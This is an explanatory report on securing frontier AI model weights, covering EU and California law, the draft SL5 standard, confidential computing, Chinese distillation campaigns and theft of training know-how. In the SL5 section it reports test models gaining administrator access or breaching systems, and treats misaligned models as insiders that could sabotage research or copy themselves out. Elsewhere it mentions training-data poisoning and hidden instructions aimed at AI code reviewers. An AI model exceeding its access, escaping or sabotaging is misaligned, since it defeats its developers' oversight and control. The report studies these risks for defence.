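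In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to that of employees. They include METR and SecureBio, two organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, and the consulting firm Accenture. If their work extends to the protection of the weights, they could check more than any earlier outsider. Because they have access to the company's systems, Anthropic also has to guard against theft through them.

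### Legal duties to protect weights

The EU and California have turned parts of these promises into law. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines in August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duty began.

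The Act does not define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies a recognised way to comply, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance another way. Signatories must name the attackers their security should withstand, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. They must then take measures such as encrypting the weights and restricting access, or show that alternatives work as well. ASL-3 would probably not be enough on its own, because it does not cover insiders with access to the weights. The code does not require a particular RAND level, and it exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one.

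California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by outsiders and insiders. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply with weak protections if its framework promises nothing stronger. Anthropic keeps a separate document for SB 53, so breaking a promise in the RSP does not automatically break the law.

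The two systems also differ on when a company must report a theft. Under the EU code, a company must report the exfiltration of weights within five days of learning about it. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, so a company may not have to tell California that a foreign state has copied its best model. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed national legislation that would count the theft of weights as a critical safety incident even if no one was harmed.

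## The draft SL5 standard of 2026

RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, its highest security level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) specifies what a developer would need to build to reach it. The draft, version 0.1 from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new kinds of chip. Unlike password rules, which a company can change in a week, security features can't be added to a chip that already exists.

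### The task force and its assumed attacker

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that started in March 2025 at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. About 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data-centre firms take part in the task force's technical work. The draft's acknowledgements include the head of information security at OpenAI, the deputy head at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). They do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft, and no company has to follow it.

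The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding they need it. A developer could build the facilities first and accept the daily inconvenience only when a model becomes dangerous enough to need SL5.

The assumed attacker is the one RAND described for SL5, a state operation with about 1,000 specialists, a budget of up to $1 billion and years to work. Thiergart and colleagues expect such an effort mainly against a company close to fully automating its AI research, because a rival state would badly want to steal or sabotage that ability.

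The timetable may be too slow for this purpose. The draft mentions that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's page about the project's aims, says SL5 will probably come after automated research unless something changes. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. This makes such a delay more likely, although the threshold is lower than full automation.

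### The layers from the outside in

The outermost layer is a network with no connection to the internet or other outside systems. A hacker abroad cannot connect to it, even with a stolen password or a zero-day. The network can span several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

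This isolation slows down everyday work. Engineers can't download a software library when they need one, and new data has to wait in a separate staging area for checks. The public also can't reach anything on the network, so a developer can't sell access to a model from inside it. Thiergart and colleagues expect that a company close to automating its research will gain more from using its best model internally than from selling it. A developer that still depends on customers would have to sell them a weaker model or leave its best one outside SL5.

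This network contains weight enclaves, smaller isolated networks for the machines that handle the weights directly. Only software that has passed tests and carries a digital signature may run there. Researchers can't type code into a live session, because nobody would have checked it. This rule blocks the simplest insider theft, in which an employee with legitimate access runs a short program that copies the weights.

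It also ends the quick trial and error that researchers are used to. The draft softens this by allowing unreviewed experiments, including those that AI models write, in confined environments elsewhere on the isolated network. These experiments can send requests to the model but can't read its weights.

Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how much data can leave, to slow an intruder who already controls the machines inside. The draft leaves each developer to set the limit based on the model's size and how long a theft should take. It assumes that the weights are much larger than the output people need, and calls for other controls if they are not.

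To stay under the cap, a developer can delete the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or summarise results before they leave the enclave. The strongest model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave would carry out. These methods leave out detail that researchers may need to work out why an experiment failed.

The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. They have soundproof walls, no windows unless safety codes demand them, and double-door entrances that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Shielding and filtered power lines prevent spies from picking up the signals that computers give off. Racks that hold the weights need a further shield that cuts the power of radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones must stay outside,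 so nobody can join a video call from these rooms. Shielding is hard to add later, so a company that hasn't planned for it may need a new building.

Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. As under Anthropic's ASL-3, sensitive operations on the weights also need two people's approval, which makes bribery and blackmail harder. At least one of the two must have the highest clearance. The company repeats its background checks every 13 to 18 months, more often for higher clearances. Employees with higher clearances have to report foreign contacts and travel, and at the top level they accept restrictions on future jobs. All this takes time, and some good candidates will prefer a less intrusive employer.

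### Confidential computing, step by step

The innermost layer is the AI chip. A developer can encrypt weights in storage and on the network, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Methods for calculating on encrypted numbers exist but are not yet practical for large models. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can therefore read the weights while the model runs.

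Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how a developer can use it to protect a model in use:

1. The hardware sets aside a protected area and encrypts its memory. Not even the operating system can read it, and the usual tools for inspecting a running program don't work there.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the code it loads and signs the result with a secret key of its own. The signed document is called an attestation.
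3. A separate service that holds the key to the encrypted weights checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved code.
4. If the two match, the service releases the key, but only to the protected area.
5. The protected area decrypts the weights, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it out.

With this arrangement, a developer can rent servers without trusting the cloud company's staff with its weights. A hacker who takes over the operating system sees only encrypted data. But an attestation proves only which code is running, so it remains valid even if the approved code has a flaw that leaks the weights. RAND therefore wants developers to audit that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that an insecure backup of the weights can undo the protection.

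AI chips make the weights harder to protect because they are separate from the server's main processor. In one design, the main processor decrypts the weights in its own protected area and encrypts them again for the AI chip, so the developer has to trust both. The draft calls for a stricter design in which only the AI chip can decrypt the weights and the rest of the server passes along data it can't read. The chip must also reject unsigned code, encrypt everything it sends to other chips, and resist physical tampering.

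Commercial chips did not meet these requirements when the draft appeared. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation and code checks depend on the protected area of the main processor, so an attacker who breaks that area may get past the AI chip's defences too. Existing chips also can't stop an attacker from combining permitted operations in a harmful order. If one operation copies numbers to a work area and another sends out that area's contents, the two together could leak weights, even though each is harmless alone.

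Thiergart and colleagues see two possible remedies. The chip's built-in software could accept operations only in an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Or the developer could merge many small operations into larger blocks and check that no combination of blocks leaks data. Merging does not require the chip maker's help, but it makes the developer's software harder to write.

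The makers of commercial chips also exclude physical attacks from the protection they claim for confidential computing. Since 2025, academic researchers have shown in experiments that someone who could open a server and attach inexpensive equipment to its memory connections could defeat the protection on widely used processors, and in some cases forge attestations. Such an attacker needs to reach the machine, so guards and escorts remain necessary even with good chips. The finding is more troubling for a developer that runs its model in someone else's data centre, because the people with physical access are not its own employees.

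New chips take years to design, and developers have to state their security requirements before the design is final. A developer that wants suitable chips by 2028 therefore needs to be talking to chip makers already. The draft lists whether such chips will be available in time as an open question.

### What the draft leaves unsettled

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough. Employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the company checks it against sources it can legally use. It can't search intelligence files for signs that an applicant works for a foreign service. Laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely it can monitor employees, and it's unclear how to run equivalent checks on people who aren't US citizens. The two-person rule is partly a response to this weakness,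 but it offers little protection if a state places two people in the company.

Training a model across several sites is another unsolved problem. Each weight enclave must stay within one facility and can't connect directly to another enclave. Anything too large for the output cap has to travel on encrypted drives. The draft speculates that sites could train separately and exchange their updates by courier once a day. A 90-day training run would have about 90 exchanges, whereas chips that train a model together normally exchange updates thousands of times. Couriers would be unnecessary if engineers could secure long-distance connections against a state, but the experts don't know whether that is possible.

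Incoming data is a danger even on an isolated network. Someone could plant text in training data that gives the model a hidden weakness, or hide instructions in code that an AI reviewer will read. The draft requires automated screening of all outside data, with people reviewing at least a sample of what the software flags. This would catch crude attacks, but the draft states that even the best available screening can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker, the kind SL5 is designed to defend against.

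Under the draft, the company's own security chief certifies a building, but who should do this is still an open question. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether the chief's certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval. The chief has an incentive to approve, since refusing to certify a new data centre may leave billions of dollars' worth of chips idle.

The draft also treats a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as an insider that might sabotage research or copy itself out. It adds no specific measures against such a model, on the grounds that defences against states largely overlap with defences against misaligned models. This reasoning is only partly convincing. The output cap and the confined environments work against both spies and models, but background checks and the threat of prison do not apply to software. A model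 also works inside the enclave all day, and under this design it may write the experiments and help to review code.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud. By the end of the month, Anthropic had also reported that one of its models breached a system during a safety test, according to International Business Times' *An OpenAI Model Recently Breached Its Testing Environment, Raising Security Concerns* (2026). The task force says future versions of the standard will probably address this threat more directly.

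### The case for government help

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues that companies won't reach SL5 by themselves because they face competition and each bears only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state plants a hidden weakness for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime.

Both problems would justify a law or a subsidy, but governments also have things companies can't buy. Intelligence agencies know which foreign services are targeting which laboratories. The US government has anti-tampering technology that it has so far kept partly to itself, and encryption devices that only it and its contractors may use. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA hold exercises every three months in which they attack important AI systems using zero-days, physical break-ins and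 the logins of supposed rogue employees. A commercial testing firm can't legally or practically imitate a foreign state to that extent.

The most ambitious part of the proposal is a set of government-owned data centres. The US government would first study what SL5 requires and then build small prototypes that can run models but not train them. In an emergency, these could also house a model that its developer discovers, after training, is too dangerous for its existing facilities. Full-scale sites would follow, and private partners would operate them, much as contractors run the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

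Recent reports suggest that the gap is large. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* relays a Financial Times article of 4 December 2026, which reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security practices, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact grade, but in its own risk report of August 2026, Anthropic excludes sophisticated state attackers and adds that no leading developer can stop them.

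Attackers far below that level can also get into these companies. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. A break-in does not by itself give an attacker the weights, but a state with 1,000 specialists would presumably get further than three people.

Developers are trying to gain some of the missing expertise themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI and Anthropic have recruited from US intelligence. Former officers know how spies work, but they no longer have access to current classified files and have no more legal power than other employees.

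Other experts also want the government involved. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society which security projects matter most and which would achieve the most for their cost. The table shows the top six projects in each ranking.

| Rank | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI | A public library of security tools and guidance |
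| 2 | Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports | Specifications for the most demanding attack tests |
| 3 | Permission systems for AI agents | Playbooks for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | A risk-management framework for AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Studying how AI systems might attack the computers they run on |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships on AI security | Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports |

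The experts rated a government task most important and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. The cheaper improvements are mostly documents and procedures, which a company could start on while it waits for chips and buildings. Only information sharing is near the top of both lists.

The ranking is weaker support for Nevo's case than it seems, because Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND report, also co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*. Lahav's company Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, sells attack tests and audits, and would profit if governments and developers followed several of the recommendations. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs that it had influenced the results.

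### Objections to cost, pace and concentrated power

Nevo expects the full-scale government data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. That is a lot for a security programme, but Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in one quarter of 2026, so the industry could pay a large share. A stronger objection is that engineers may find out after construction that a different design would have been better, since the chips do not exist yet and the draft gives no figure for the output cap. Building small prototypes first would reduce this risk but delay the full-scale data centres.

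The loss of speed is harder to dismiss. Rosen says developers would have to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access, and Mehta notes that this could slow the improvement of their models. Anthropic has doubted that isolated networks are feasible within one to two years. Nevo answers that developing the tools doesn't slow anyone down, since companies don't have to use them until a model needs that protection. That is true of developing the tools, but using them would slow a developer down just when its model had become most valuable and competition was fiercest.

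To use invented numbers, suppose a developer is eight months ahead of a hostile state's own programme and isolation slows its work by 20% for a year. The slowdown would shorten the lead by 2.4 months, while a theft would eliminate it. Isolation therefore preserves more of the lead on average if it lowers the chance of theft that year by more than 30 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, which strengthens the case for isolation. A shorter lead or a greater slowdown would weaken it.

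SL5 could also concentrate power. Only the richest developers could afford such facilities, so a legal requirement to use them might shut out smaller competitors. If the government owned the facilities, whoever controlled the government would physically control the country's most capable models, and could use them for surveillance or favour a friendly company. Secrecy meant to keep spies out would also make it harder for journalists, courts and outside researchers to discover such abuse.

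Supporters can reply that a handful of executives already control these models, and that SL5 restricts those executives too. If two people must approve every operation on the weights, a chief executive can't secretly make a copy. But that protects only against individuals who break the rules, not against a company or government that writes the rules for its own benefit. Nevo's proposal does not explain who would decide what the models in a government-owned data centre may do.

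## The distillation campaigns of 2024 to 2026

A developer that keeps its weights secret still sells the model's answers, and a rival can use those answers to train another model. In 2026 Anthropic and then the US government accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale through networks of fake accounts. China's government rejects the accusations, and specialists disagree about how much the answers contributed to the companies' progress.

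### What a model can learn from another model's answers

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the training as a search for the student S that minimises the sum of L(S(xᵢ), T(xᵢ)) over all prompts xᵢ, where S(xᵢ) is the student's answer, T(xᵢ) is the teacher's, and L measures how far the student's answer is from the teacher's.

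In the original 2015 version of distillation, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this is impossible through a commercial interface, which doesn't reveal enough about those probabilities. Customers mostly see only the words the teacher chose. A thief with the weights would see all the probabilities and could query the model without limits, so stolen weights would also make distillation easier.

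A project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University shows that a small amount of text can be useful for distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes the researchers' paper from November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Alibaba's earlier training had already enabled the model to use multiple languages, recall facts and write code.

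The student model can pick up a style of reasoning or a skill such as using software tools, but it learns little about subjects that the prompts don't cover. The Reuters review concludes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

Answers are most useful for distillation when they include the teacher model's intermediate reasoning, which many companies hide. Anthropic says DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

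Recovering a model's actual weights through its interface is a different attack from distillation, and it has worked only for small parts of large models. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in queries. That layer turns a list of d internal numbers into a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. Because all the scores depend on the same d numbers, they follow a pattern that reveals both d and the layer, up to a change of coordinates. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their interfaces, chiefly to limit customers' access to detailed token scores. Zhao and colleagues consider full recovery impractical for models with billions of weights.

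### The accusations

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models' hidden reasoning around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic published a report that blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax for the 16 million exchanges with Claude from 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, while the other two concentrated on coding and tool use. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

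Anthropic identified the companies through internet addresses, payment details and data attached to the requests. In Moonshot's case, that data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records. It also competes with these companies and supports restrictions on selling them chips.

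*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of a later, larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account each day, which would not be unusual for a busy customer.

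On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns by mostly Chinese actors. The campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to the passage quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* adds that Kratsios promised to share intelligence with US companies and help them develop defences. In July the administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. At the same time, it defended "legitimate" distillation, which developers use to make smaller and more efficient models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

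On 8 September the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published their joint advisory on six companies. The table combines Anthropic's figures with details of the advisory reported in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

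| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the US agencies alleged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Distillation of 18 US models for Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Distillation of Claude and Gemini for its M2 model |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Use of Claude and GPT-5 to improve Qwen's customer service and agents |
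| StepFun | No figure | Use of Claude and GPT-5 to improve the coding of its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | No figure | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had never presented that figure as its total cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek's technical report said the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

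Some of the allegations don't fit the models' release dates. SecureWorld relays the claims that DeepSeek's campaign helped train V3 and R1, and that its targets included Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of those targets came out, so they can only have contributed to later versions. The advisory also repeats Anthropic's account of MiniMax's 24-hour switch. The agencies therefore seem to have relied partly on the companies' own findings, which makes the advisory less independent than it looks.

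The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. The Chinese government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation in general but don't instruct companies to distil American models.

### The Chinese replies

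DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February, according to Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

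China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest official reply earlier, on 27 July, after the accusation against Moonshot. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry says the accusations lack evidence and a legal basis. It also argues that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them, and that many US companies distil Chinese models themselves.

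The argument about timing is somewhat convincing for particular models. Lambert, for example, thinks Fable 5 appeared too late to have much influence on Kimi K3. But the argument doesn't clear the companies of distillation in general, because a developer can collect answers from older models for months and switch to a new one within a day.

The charge of a double standard is partly right. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published that model's weights, so Thinking Machines did not need to create fake accounts or evade a regional ban.

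Calling distillation "theft" overstates how clear the law is. Distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, but breaking a contract is different from stealing a trade secret. American AI companies also face lawsuits from writers and artists whose work they used for training without permission. In talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their US counterparts that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

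### How much text the companies collected

The number of exchanges means little without their length. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for coding agents that read long files. The next table also shows the result for 1,000 tokens per exchange, which is closer to the length of an ordinary chat.

| Company | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 tokens each | At 25,000 tokens each |
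|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 billion | 130 billion | 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 29 billion | 288 billion | 720 billion |

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens before fine-tuning it, according to its technical report. Even on the highest estimate, the data MiniMax collected from Claude is only about 2% of that, and the data DeepSeek collected is 0.025%. The amounts are much larger relative to fine-tuning sets. Olmo 3's main fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks a set ten times larger would be reasonable. MiniMax could have built a set of that larger size from Claude alone, while DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have been enough for little more than an experiment.

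These figures could be too low, because they cover only the accounts Anthropic caught and leave out other American models. They could also be too high. The agencies wrote of billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, which, taken literally, points to the first column. Developers also throw away many answers, and Lambert says training on a particular teacher's answers sometimes makes the student worse.

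### Whether distillation is the core of their progress

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The strongest reason to doubt the American view is that developers now train models differently. Much of the recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems, and training reinforces whatever led to success. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that reinforcement learning produces the big gains and requires the model's own attempts, so another model's answers are a poor substitute. DeepSeek had already shown in its R1 paper that reinforcement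 learning could teach a model to reason without examples from a teacher, though less efficiently.

Distilled answers still help at the start, because a model that fails every task has no successes to learn from. A hypothetical model that solves one problem in 1,000 needs about 1,000 attempts for each success. If some good examples raise its success rate to 5%, it needs about 20. A fairly small set of answers can therefore save a lot of computing power in a new field.

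Distillation can also help reinforcement learning more directly. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and that companies collect tasks as well as solutions. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert replies that the number of grading requests was very small, that such graders are unreliable, and that using the most expensive models for grading would cost too much. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a company that loses access to Claude might do nearly as well with an open-weight model.

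Neither Lambert nor Beren has inside knowledge of the Chinese companies. Both have worked with distilled data, and Beren's employer, the AI company Zyphra, uses it. But the token counts support their view better than the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. For some of the six companies, the answers could have supplied much of the data for one important stage of training, but the companies still had to build the base models and do the reinforcement learning.

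### What losing access would cost

So far, blocking distillation seems to have delayed these companies' work. If distillation were indispensable, blocking it should bring them nearly to a halt. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but did not. One unnamed person said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.AI had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said that new US limits on renting advanced chips abroad could push the release into 2027.

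This is a single anonymous account of one model, and it does not separate the effect of the safeguards from other causes. Z.AI released another model, GLM-5.4, that same week. The article's claim that Moonshot's interval between major releases could double to a year or more is about losing access to chips, not about distillation.

Companies that lose access can pay people to write training examples instead. Beren points out that American developers already spend billions of dollars on solutions from human experts, and sees no shortage of such experts in China. Because human answers cost more and take longer to collect, Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers most, since large technology companies have plenty of data from their own products.

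### Defences and their cost to honest users

The simplest defence is to check who opens an account. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters had exploited most. It can also ban suspicious accounts, but the resellers replace them. The checks may have made fraud more expensive, but they did not stop it. Two months after Anthropic described these measures, Alibaba allegedly began a campaign that used about as many accounts as the three earlier campaigns combined and involved far more exchanges.

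Developers also use classifiers, programs that look for suspicious patterns across many accounts. A single request for help with data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of near-identical requests from coordinated accounts suggest distillation. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately hit their usage limit and groups of accounts that are active at the same times. Zhao and colleagues warn that newer distillation methods need fewer queries and so leave less of a pattern to detect.

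Because the distillers spread their requests over several companies, the agencies want those companies and their cloud providers to share what they see. Anthropic already shares some technical indicators. SecureWorld notes that there is no established way to do this more widely, and that the advisory does not specify who would run such a system or what legal protection participants would need.

A third approach makes the answers less useful for training. Hiding the model's reasoning, or showing only a summary, removes the part that Lambert considers most important for the student model. But honest users then have a harder time seeing where an answer went wrong, and researchers have a harder time studying how the model works. Early academic work on reasoning models built on the full reasoning that Google's Gemini showed before Google hid it.

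The agencies go further and suggest secretly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, for instance by making the reasoning shallower. The changes are kept secret because a distiller who noticed them would switch to another account. But a customer wrongly suspected of distilling wouldn't know to complain. The agencies want companies to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes, but companies must first identify which users are researchers or evaluators.

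Even an accurate classifier could flag more honest customers than distillers. Suppose that 25,000 of a service's 10 million accounts belong to distillers, and that the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 22,500 distillers and 99,750 honest customers, so more than four in five of the accounts that got worse answers would belong to honest customers. A company can make fewer of these mistakes by acting only when several independent signs point to distillation, but it will then miss more distillers.

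Anthropic's report gives no figures for how well its defences work or how often they affect honest customers, so Z.AI's reported delay is the main public sign that such defences have an effect. Lambert doubts that anyone can fully prevent distillation while selling access to a model through an API. A company could offer its best model only inside its own products, but it would lose the customers who build software on that model.

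### Know-how as another way around locked weights

A rival may care more about how a developer built a model than about the model's answers, which show what it can do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this knowledge "algorithmic insights". It includes model designs and training methods, techniques for improving a finished model, and ways to run it more cheaply. Their RAND report of July 2026 draws on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts.

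They list 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as RAND's 2024 study of weights. Most come from that study, but six are new:

- former employees who take knowledge with them
- people who coax information out of staff in conversation
- surveillance from outside the company's premises
- surveillance from inside them
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- poisoned training data that later makes a model leak insights

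None of the first five requires the attacker to move a large file, so a cap on outgoing data does nothing against them. A company's AI systems, such as a coding assistant with access to all of its software, could also reveal a secret technique to an employee who isn't supposed to see it.

The experts considered several attack vectors feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and compromised software components. The scores are rough because the researchers combined the experts' yes-or-no ratings and converted them to a five-point scale. A high score may therefore mean that many experts thought an attack was possible, not that it would usually succeed.

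A thief can run stolen weights at once, while a stolen training method helps only someone with enough chips, data and skilled engineers, who can then apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, stealing a method that halves the requirement gains the thief about eight months of average progress, or less if the thief would soon have discovered the method anyway.

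They mainly recommend compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the two lowest of their five levels, this mostly extends normal company practice. At the top two, a company might need isolated buildings, intensive background checks and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The burden would probably be greater than for protecting weights, since the rules would cover conversations and documents throughout the company. Compartments also make it harder for researchers to combine ideas or notice one another's mistakes.

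The report doesn't specify which insights a company should keep secret, and acknowledges that sharing some of them may benefit society. It suggests that a company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. This would protect a finished model from most state operations but leave those states a much easier way to learn how to build the next one.

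## The marginal risk test for open release

A developer considering whether to publish a model's weights has to ask how much harm the release would add beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. This added harm is called the marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed a six-step test for assessing it. The US Commerce Department used the same idea in its 2024 report on open weights, and several AI companies have written versions of it into their safety policies.

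### The six steps

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. List the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence of what the open model adds, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond with new measures.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

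The test adapts a method from computer security, where engineers describe the likely attacker before they choose defences. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. Their conclusions may still be right, but the studies alone don't show that open models make society less safe. For example, a chatbot that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus may add little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. Several of the 25 co-authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face.

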